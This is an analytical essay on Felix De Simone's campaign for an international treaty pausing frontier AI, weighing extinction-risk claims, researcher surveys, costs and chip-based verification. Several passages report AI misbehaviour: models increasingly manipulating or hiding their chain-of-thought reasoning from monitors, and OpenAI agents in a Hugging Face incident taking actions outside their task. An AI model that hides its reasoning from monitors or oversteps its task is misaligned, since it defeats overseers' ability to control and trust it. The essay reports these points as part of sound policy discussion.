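# Felix De Simone's case for an international treaty to pause frontier AI

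## Who is Felix De Simone, and what does he want governments to do?

Felix De Simone is a political organiser who campaigns for an international treaty to stop companies from building ever more powerful artificial intelligence. He works in Washington as Organizing Director of PauseAI US, a small nonprofit that lobbies Congress and holds protests for the same cause. He believes that AI companies are trying to build machines far more intelligent than people, that nobody could control such machines, and that the United States and China would therefore both lose if either country built one.

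### From pesticides to AI

De Simone came to AI from environmental campaigning. His staff biography in PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (2024), a plan for mailing material on AI risk to some 600 federal officials and governors, lists grassroots campaigns in Michigan, Massachusetts and California. The Massachusetts campaign led to a clean-energy act, and the California campaign led to limits on bee-killing pesticides. De Simone has written that he met with about 60 legislative offices during those two campaigns and helped persuade both legislatures, against opposition from the fossil fuel and pesticide industries. His share of the credit is hard to judge because this is his own account, written for potential donors, and he doesn't name the bills.

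He had also been a leader of the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members worry about AI. Holly Elmore, the evolutionary biologist who founded and runs PauseAI US, vouched for him in the comments under a fundraising appeal by PauseAI US (2024). She conceded that he was young and didn't have many years of experience at anything, but said he had the kinds of experience she wanted.

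He moved to Washington in August 2024, where he met with congressional staff and held workshops that taught volunteers to write to their legislators. In his spare time he was writing a science-fiction novel about a flourishing world that has paused AI. He introduced himself as Organizing Director at a rally on 13 April 2026, the latest dated evidence that he holds the post.

### PauseAI US and PauseAI

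PauseAI US, Elmore's group, is legally separate from PauseAI, which lists it as a California nonprofit corporation registered on 24 January 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025) describes PauseAI as a network of local organisations, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, and treats PauseAI US as one of its most prominent local branches.

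PauseAI and PauseAI US shared people and aims for a while. PauseAI named De Simone as leader of its volunteer lobbying team, and Elmore told donors in 2024 that PauseAI US would lobby for "the PauseAI proposal" whoever was in the White House. In 2026, PauseAI published *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, which withdrew its support from the American group's current leadership because of attacks on people's character. They disagree mostly about how Elmore talks about people who work at AI companies or defend them. They don't disagree about the treaty, but PauseAI's documents are no longer a reliable guide to PauseAI US's views, and they were never De Simone's own words.

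### What he has published

There is little text on AI in his own words. The longest piece is *A future worth fighting for*, a speech he gave to close to 100 people in front of the Capitol at that April 2026 rally and later posted on his Substack page. The rally coincided with PauseCon DC, a lobbying conference that PauseAI US organised for its volunteers. Most of his listeners presumably agreed with him already, and his task was to motivate them to press their politicians. So he relied more on images than on evidence, mainly that of a NASA that straps astronauts to rockets it cannot steer.

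In November 2024, De Simone described what he tells congressional offices, and why, in two comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. PauseAI US was running out of money, and a reader who liked its protests but had doubts about its lobbying had asked what the lobbying added to other groups' work and why anyone should expect De Simone to be good at it. De Simone was helping to raise funds, so his remarks on how well the meetings went call for some caution. The arguments he reports are probably the ones he uses.

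In the recruiting notice *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, De Simone (2025) sought volunteers to run local chapters for five to ten hours a week and stated the group's demands in one sentence.

Op-eds by De Simone and long interviews with him are hard to find. The PauseAI US newsletter, for which Reletter's *PauseAI US* page listed eleven issues, goes out under the organisation's name, not his. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is a useful account of the conference, but it gives an attendee's view rather than De Simone's.

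### A few terms

A frontier AI model is a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the model, computers repeatedly feed it vast amounts of text and other data, measure the errors in its predictions, and adjust the parameters to reduce them. This takes weeks or months.

Compute is the amount of computing work needed to train an AI model. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. The most important figure below is 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly what a top AI chip managed in 2023, would take more than 300 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take under two weeks. People who want to limit AI focus so much on chips because training at this scale requires a very large and expensive collection of them.

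Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of training stronger ones. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was at the frontier in 2023 but is now far behind it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Campaigners use "pause" to mean a halt to training more powerful frontier models until someone can show that they are safe. People could keep using existing models.

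### The demand

De Simone wants the US government to negotiate an international pause on frontier AI. In his Capitol speech he calls for a deal with China, and in his 2025 notice he calls for a "global AI Treaty", so other states would have to join. In these texts, he never asks the United States or any single company to stop while its rivals continue.

De Simone doesn't think domestic regulation would be enough. In one of his 2024 comments, he contrasted PauseAI US with the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, two American groups that in his view worked mostly on domestic rules. He thought PauseAI US might make a special contribution by convincing members of Congress that international coordination is both feasible and necessary. In his view, superintelligence would be a catastrophe whoever built it, and a law that binds only American companies would leave others free to build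 it. He supports domestic rules as a supplement to a treaty. The 2025 notice calls for federal and state safeguards alongside the treaty, and in 2024 he ran letter-writing workshops during the hearings on SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models.

De Simone circulated invitations to PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty*, which gave the most concrete version of the first step by calling on the State Department to begin negotiations.

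De Simone is less clear about what the treaty would forbid, because he refers to two different policies. In the note that introduces the printed speech, he describes volunteers lobbying for "an international treaty to pause AI development". In the speech, he proposes a deal "to ban superintelligent AI that imperils the world".

A pause on frontier development would forbid a company from training a model somewhat better than its last one at writing software but still worse than people at many other things. A ban on superintelligence would allow that training run and later ones, until somebody judged that the next might produce superintelligence. The pause therefore requires a far larger sacrifice in the short term. The ban requires little sacrifice until late in AI development, but it relies on regulators recognising superintelligence before a company has built it, and nobody knows how much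 compute that would take. The two can also differ in duration, since a pause is temporary by definition and a ban can be permanent. Senator Bernie Sanders has treated them as separate measures, calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

De Simone's phrase about AI "that imperils the world" is ambiguous too. It could mean all superintelligence, on the grounds that all of it is dangerous, or only the dangerous kind. *PauseAI Capitol Day of Action*, PauseAI US's public call for the same rally, is similarly ambiguous in its demand to ban "unsafe superhuman AI". De Simone's 2025 wording is clearer because it makes the ban conditional, preventing smarter-than-human AI "until we know how to make it safe".

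The two demands fit together if the ban is the goal and the pause is the means. PauseAI openly treats them this way. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes write that humanity should not build superintelligent systems until it knows how to control them, and they call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". De Simone may well think the same, but he doesn't make the connection in his own texts. The connection also needs an argument, because someone could accept a ban on superintelligence and still ask why training has to stop so long before that point.

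### What he leaves open, and how PauseAI fills it in

De Simone doesn't say how powerful a model must be to fall under the pause, or how long the pause would last. He wants it to continue "until we know how to make it safe," but doesn't say who would decide this or what evidence they would need. A rally speech doesn't need technical thresholds, and PauseAI US has said it expects most of its impact to come from making milder safety measures politically possible. Still, the cost of a pause depends almost entirely on which models it covers and how long it lasts.

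PauseAI (2024) did write such details down in a proposal, and the version of 9 October 2024 dates from De Simone's first months in Washington. Elmore promised to lobby for the proposal, so it was then the closest thing to a full statement of what De Simone's employer wanted.

| Point | De Simone's texts | PauseAI's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the treaty stops | "AI development", or superintelligent AI; no figure | Training general systems with over 10¹² parameters, or over 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or with capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's |
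| Who signs | The US and China, as part of a "global" treaty | All UN member states |
| Who decides | Not stated | A new agency similar to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog |
| When training resumes | When "we know how to make it safe" | When developers can guarantee safety, and only under strong democratic control; possibly never |
| One country stopping alone | Not requested | Urged immediately, above all on the US |
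| Exemptions | Not stated | Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer |

Any one of PauseAI's three triggers is enough to stop a training run. The threshold is now out of date because companies have long since trained models well beyond GPT-4. A treaty on these terms would now have to settle what happens to systems that already exceed the threshold and are in daily use. Da Rui and Fournes state PauseAI's current demand as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development", without giving a numerical threshold.

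PauseAI's proposal concedes that no country or company will give up its competitive advantage for long while others continue. This is compatible with its position on stopping alone if a national pause is a stopgap, and da Rui and Fournes write that a unilateral pause is not a long-term solution.

The standard for resuming development matters more. A guarantee of safety is a very high standard, and PauseAI accepts that nobody may ever meet it. De Simone's standard seems lower. He praises NASA because its engineers understand how spacecraft work and inspect every part, yet nobody guarantees that a rocket won't explode. He seems to be asking for the kind of understanding that mature engineering has, with some risk remaining. He also leaves out a political condition that his own director, Holly Elmore, includes. In her profile on the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* page, she describes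 a pause that lasts until development is safe and "representative oversight" is in place. If engineers solved the control problem before such oversight existed, the pause in De Simone's 2025 notice could end, but Elmore's would continue.

Training gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, and PauseAI worries that people might one day train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests considering limits on publishing new training algorithms and on advances in chips. De Simone doesn't propose such limits, but any pause meant to last for decades will have to deal with falling training costs.

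### The argument in five steps

De Simone doesn't number his steps. The ordered steps below come from both the speech and the 2024 comments, because the speech doesn't cover how countries would check on one another.

1. People could not control superintelligence. Humans got where they are through intelligence, he argues, and machines with vastly more of it could outsmart us.
2. The outcome is the same whoever builds it. He tells congressional offices to stop thinking of the technology as a "weapon" that serves the first country to own it, and to think of it as a "doomsday device".
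3. So the race has no winner. If American superintelligence would be as deadly to Americans as the Chinese kind, then getting there before China gains the United States nothing.
4. Rivals have made such deals before, and they can check this one. He cites the ban on above-ground nuclear tests that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 1980s treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For checking, he points to methods such as chip tracking and the detection of large training runs.
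5. So governments should negotiate now. He fears that the United States will otherwise step up an arms race with China, and that the race will produce superintelligence before anyone can control it.

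## Why does he think the danger outweighs the benefits of going on?

De Simone makes the extinction argument in only a few sentences of his Capitol speech. He says intelligence brought humans this far, so machines with vastly more of it could outsmart people and escape their control. He concludes that whoever builds such machines ends "the human experiment".

A superintelligence would be dangerous if its aims conflicted with people's interests, but the speech doesn't explain why they would. Greater intelligence alone need not be a threat. A good lawyer can outsmart most of her clients, and they benefit because she is on their side. De Simone seems to assume that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning to get it to try to do the right thing by human standards. That assumption fits his 2025 demand for a ban until somebody does.

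Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, states the missing premise. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment", and he thinks most people could then die. He is more careful than De Simone, since he allows that alignment might succeed and that people might lose control without everyone dying. But Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

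One could also resist the argument by denying that such machines will be built. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that AI can sustain recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its own language model, but within a framework that people designed. Klainerman sees no way for such a process to invent something like calculus or general relativity. He also thinks that human intelligence depends on bodily experience and imagination, which machines lack.

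In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that an AI doesn't need to match every human ability to be very dangerous, only to surpass enough of them. This is an answer to the point about bodies and imagination, since a system that plans, persuades and breaks into computers better than people do could escape control even if it has never felt hunger. His case on self-improvement is mostly a forecast. Internal results give him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at this speed until AI drives its own development. He has seen results that Klainerman hasn't, but outsiders can't check them.

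### A weapon or a doomsday device

De Simone tells congressional offices that frontier AI is like a doomsday device, which would kill its owner along with everyone else, rather than a weapon that serves whoever commands it. On this view, the usual case for racing China fails.

The distinction is a clear way to put his conclusion, but it isn't additional evidence for it. A superintelligence that its builder can control is a weapon, so anyone who rejects the extinction argument will reject the label too.

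De Simone's claim that the outcome is the same whoever builds superintelligence also fits badly with his comparison, elsewhere in the speech, of AI development to a rocket with a 20% chance of blowing up. If superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone, it has an 80% chance of doing something else, which might include giving its owner enormous power. Most people would refuse that gamble, but a government that expected its rival to take it might not. De Simone doesn't discuss that government's reasoning.

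De Simone also doesn't discuss AI that falls short of superintelligence, and such AI is often much more like a weapon. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. An official could agree with De Simone about superintelligence but still want the United States to lead in less capable AI, and so support a ban on superintelligence but not a pause.

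### The rocket nobody can steer

De Simone makes his moral case mainly through a comparison with NASA. He asks listeners to imagine NASA strapping people to rockets that it couldn't steer and that had a 20% chance of exploding. People would be appalled, but he thinks AI companies are doing exactly this "right now", with the whole planet on board.

Pachocki's essay supports the part about steering surprisingly well, given that he works for one of the companies De Simone attacks. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of compute and then study the result, somewhat as neuroscientists study a brain. They can explain small mechanisms inside it but not its behaviour as a whole, so they understand it far less well than NASA's engineers understand their rockets.

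OpenAI checks its models mainly by monitoring their chain of thought, the words in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise those words during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad aims in them. Pachocki reports that this monitoring works less and less well. The reasoning now mixes with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without putting it into words. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed "for much longer".

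Still, developers have partial control over today's models. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though he is judging his own company's product. He also describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents kept to one boundary, not manipulating people, but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training. Developers' means of checking their control are also getting weaker as the models get stronger.

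De Simone's "right now" is also too strong. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is among the most worried people in the industry, yet he rates the risk from existing models as "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. He worries about future systems that might improve themselves. In De Simone's terms, the companies are still building the rocket. The case for a pause still holds, since a dangerous launch has to be stopped before it happens, but how far in advance to stop it is an open question.

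NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of about 1.5%, and grounded the fleet for more than two years after each loss. If a careful agency treats a 1.5% risk to a crew of volunteers this way, even a 2% risk to eight billion people who were never asked is very hard to justify. De Simone's argument therefore doesn't depend on the risk being as high as 20%.

But the shuttle figure comes from counting flights, and estimates of extinction risk have no such record behind them. Axios says a 10% estimate inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Estimates for rockets have also been badly wrong. After the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle had ranged from about 1 in 100, from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. The engineers turned out to be about right.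 This is a reason to listen to people who work closely with AI, but also to avoid treating 20% as anything like a failure rate.

### Where the double-digit odds come from

De Simone says that executives trying to build superintelligence "routinely admit" a double-digit chance that it could destroy humanity. This is partly right. According to Axios, Elon Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. The head of OpenAI signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it included no number. De Simone's appeal to Nobel Prize winners is better supported, because Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction.

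Support from inside the companies became much stronger five months after the speech, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

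Coxon's decision to quit is hard to reconcile with critics' claim that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. A better reason to be cautious about warnings from people in AI safety is that those already worried about extinction are more likely to enter the field. GDN Online also noted that Hubinger didn't explain how he thought AI would wipe people out.

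Surveys reach beyond this small circle. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Different groups of respondents estimated the probability of slightly different things:

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
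| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. De Simone's 20% is close to the mean answer about loss of control but twice the median.

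Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet its median in the table is twice as high, probably because wording changes the answers a lot. Grace and colleagues warn about this, citing an experiment in which college graduates gave answers almost a million times apart depending on how researchers put the question. Only 15% of the people contacted for Grace and colleagues' survey took part.

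Researchers with such views don't necessarily want a pause. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities because they think it hides how varied researchers' concerns are. In mid-2024 they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. The two surveys can both be right, because someone may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. But De Simone's picture of a field warning that the world is "racing off the edge of a cliff" doesn't match what most researchers said.

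More recent evidence is mixed. In November, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) that more than half of the researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans by then. Their odds for extinction are presumably lower, since it is a much worse outcome, and this counts against De Simone's 20%. But they see about five times as much risk in the fast scenario, which supports his view that the speed of development matters.

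### What a pause would cost

When people object that a pause would stop progress, De Simone advises presenting it as "pro-safe innovation" and comparing AI with aviation and nuclear power, which governments already regulate. In the speech, he says innovation and safety "are not antonyms" and cites NASA as proof. He calls himself a "giant space nerd" and hopes humanity will "one day touch the stars".

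The NASA example fits a pause poorly, though, because engineers made rockets safer by building them, launching them and studying the ones that blew up, and a pause would stop companies from building the next model. De Simone could reply that engineers can safely learn from a failed test when the rocket is empty, whereas the first failed test of a superintelligence might kill everyone. That seems a good reply, but it justifies stopping at some point before superintelligence, not necessarily now.

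His hopes for space suggest a better answer to the objection about lost benefits. Humanity could still reach the stars after a pause, but not if it went extinct. He doesn't make this argument explicitly, and he doesn't discuss the people who would die during the pause.

Some of the benefits a pause would delay are already real. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. According to Klainerman, as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together. If governments had adopted PauseAI's thresholds in October 2024, nobody could legally have trained models that strong. A pause that began today would leave existing models in use, so the loss would be the added benefits of stronger ones. In medicine, those benefits are still mostly hoped for. Pachocki expects future aligned AI to help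 develop new therapies, and in 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that AI could speed up cures for ageing and disease.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on the risk estimate. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly eight billion. Suppose that stronger AI would prevent all of these deaths, an assumption extremely generous to the critics. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would then mean as many expected deaths as a 0.75% risk of extinction. If the extinction risk is 5% and a pause removes all of it, the pause is worth having for up to about seven years. At 20%, it is worth having for almost 27. More realistic assumptions about medicine would justify a much longer pause, and so would counting future generations, as De Simone does when he speaks of a duty to "our descendants". A pause that removes only a small part of the risk would have to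 be shorter, and De Simone never estimates how much of the risk a pause would remove.

### Would a pause ever end?

Barnett, writing when GPT-4 was the strongest model, worried mainly that a temporary pause wouldn't end. He argued that it would tend to continue by default, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, so nobody could strictly prove it safe. He cited Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months and ended in a complete phase-out. He also cited the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which became the 1963 ban on testing above ground, one of De Simone's favourite examples of success. Barnett gave counterexamples too, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which scientists soon lifted.

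Barnett thought that a pause lasting decades would also need oppressive enforcement. As training got cheaper, more people would be able to build powerful AI. Stopping them might require governments to monitor small experiments and restrict the publication of ideas, and plausibly to build "a global police state". He accepted that a clearly imminent AI catastrophe would be worse than that, but he didn't think the evidence for one was strong enough, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality quite well.

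Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, argued in the same 2023 debate that a pause could make AI more dangerous. Safety researchers would have only weak models to test their ideas on. Chips would keep improving during the pause, by a factor of about 16 in ten years, so lifting it all at once could cause a sudden jump in capabilities and leave little time to catch mistakes. Belrose also expected development to move to countries that hadn't paused.

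Events in the three years since have supported parts of both sides. Pachocki says that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with general progress, and chain-of-thought monitoring did depend on the invention of reasoning models, as Belrose would have predicted. But Pachocki also says that stronger models are harder to monitor, and that alignment may not improve fast enough to keep up. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Even so, he wants voluntary slowdowns and international coordination.

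The global treaty De Simone demands would address Belrose's point about other countries if enough of them signed it. His preferred methods of enforcement, such as tracking chips and detecting large training runs, are much milder than what Barnett feared, but they can work only while dangerous training needs a great many chips. His texts don't explain what happens after that, how to avoid a sudden jump when the pause ends, or who would have the authority to end it.

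Some proposals fall between a halt and a race. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support developing tools to deliberately control the speed of automated AI development. They want the option to slow down, but they also say AI could help create "a dramatically better future". In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under a verified deal, while the economy still changes faster than in any period of history. If something like that is possible, safety might require giving up far less than a complete halt would.

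In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put effort into institutional reform rather than a pause, because they think how fast AI's effects arrive will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They consider society's resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected defence. De Simone's texts don't address this view. His extinction argument implies the reply that society couldn't recover if AI killed everyone, but that persuades only people who already expect AI capable of this to be built.

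## Could a pause be verified, and would China agree to it?

A treaty is of little use if either side can cheat without the other noticing. In his 2024 comments, De Simone wrote that he tells congressional offices about three ways to detect cheating: chip tracking, detecting large training runs, and on-chip reporting. He doesn't explain them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that uses all three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full draft text with commentary. De Simone's comments predate it by a year and his Capitol speech doesn't mention it, so its details are MIRI's and not his.

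### Three ways to check

Chip tracking means registering each AI chip and following it from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because so few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could monitor new chips at those companies fairly easily. Chips already sold are harder to find, and inspectors could monitor China's own growing chip industry only with China's consent.

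To detect a large training run, inspectors first have to find the data centre. Scher and colleagues measure the size of data centres in H100s, a leading Nvidia chip from 2022. They think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

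Finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers, which engineers call inference, because the same chips can do both. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could insist on cables that are too slow for anything but inference. They could also rerun some of the work an operator declares and compare the results. Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, acknowledges in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it's hard to tell benign from dangerous activity. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its good answers, makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because much of the computing goes into generating answers.

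With on-chip reporting, a chip would keep a tamper-resistant record of its work for inspectors, who might also be able to switch it off remotely. That would suit armies and spy agencies, which don't want foreign officials walking around their data centres. But Scher and colleagues expect that it will take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a competent government, and today an owner could get around such a system by refusing to update the chip's built-in software. Until those versions are ready, Scher and colleagues would rely on cameras and on-site inspectors, and switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely mostly on De Simone's first two methods.

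### What MIRI's draft would forbid

De Simone gives no compute threshold. MIRI's draft has several:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Under 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

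The ban's compute threshold is a tenth of PauseAI's and below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities. It would hand over a register of their locations and serial numbers. Countries could demand inspections of suspicious sites. The United States and China would run the governing council, each with a veto. Penalties would start with sanctions and could escalate to disabling a violator's data centres.

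The limit of 16 chips comes from some simple arithmetic:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and utilisation is 40%, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days, while 16 chips take about 5 years. Scher and colleagues get 2 years for 16 chips because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that roughly doubles the chip's speed. Either way, small clusters are too slow to be much use to a cheat. But a large cluster could finish an illegal run before inspectors had arranged a visit, so inspectors need to know beforehand where the chips are.

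### Ways around the checks

A cheat could spread the work over many small sites. A hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips each would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days at the same utilisation. In practice it would take longer because the connections between sites are slow. MIRI's draft forbids linking small clusters in this way, but each one would be too small to find easily, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

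Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today could be matched with 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Training it would take 16 chips under three weeks and require nobody's approval. This is why MIRI would also restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI. Inspectors would interview the researchers able to do such work, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Without such limits, the methods De Simone names would become less effective every year.

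A pause that leaves existing models in use may also have to control what people use them for. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that running these models would do much to advance superintelligence. But by November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. He would be unlikely to propose this if models contributed little to AI research. Scher and colleagues think controlling how people use existing models would be much harder than verifying that nobody is training a new one.

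On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that this was the first time he had acknowledged that such chips were reaching China through smuggling. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

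Remote use would matter less under a treaty, because inspectors would check what a chip was doing, regardless of who was renting it. Smuggled chips would be a bigger problem than they are now, because their owners have already hidden them once and a register missing an unknown number of chips can't rule out a secret project. China wants the chips that today's export controls try to keep out, but if it joined a treaty, its own police would be obliged to help find smuggled ones, though it's unclear how hard they would look.

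### Does the race have a winner?

Scott told the same hearing that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". De Simone calls it "a race with no winners", because he thinks superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it.

A toy calculation helps to show what this disagreement depends on. Two countries each choose whether to pause or race, and *p* is the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first keeps control of it. The payoffs are invented for illustration, and aren't De Simone's:

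| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Both countries pause | 3 |
| It wins the race and keeps control | 10 |
| Its rival wins and keeps control | −20 |
| The winner loses control | −100 |

If the rival pauses, racing is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average. That's more than the 3 from a mutual pause only if *p* is above about 0.94. If the rival races, racing is better than pausing at any *p* above zero, because it gives the country some chance of getting 10 instead of −20, and if the winner loses control, the country gets −100 whether it raced or not.

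If the outcome is the same whoever wins, as De Simone claims, then *p* = 0 and nobody has a reason to race. His analogy of a rocket with a 20% chance of blowing up suggests that *p* is around 0.8. In that case, both countries prefer a mutual pause to racing ahead alone, but neither wants to be the only one that pauses. They need to trust each other, and verification can provide some of that trust.

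How much verification a country needs depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose it has an even chance of winning a race. If it thinks the winner would have a 50% chance of keeping control, it should pause as long as its rival is at least 14% likely to pause too. That threshold rises to 44% if it puts the chance of control at 80%, and to 77% at 90%. If it puts the chance of control above about 94%, no inspection system would be good enough. Officials who fear loss of control more can accept weaker verification, so it makes sense that De Simone spends so much of his meetings on that risk. But Chinese officials have to be convinced of the danger too, and he lobbies only American ones.

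The calculation assumes that racing doesn't affect *p*. If competition made both countries careless and cut the chance of control from 50% to below about 42%, pausing would be the better choice even against a rival who raced. De Simone could make this argument without claiming that control is impossible.

### What the Cold War treaties did

De Simone's evidence that rivals can make such deals comes mostly from two treaties. The first, signed in 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It provided for no inspections, and each side relied on its own monitoring equipment. It didn't cover underground tests, which were hard to detect, and both superpowers continued those for decades.

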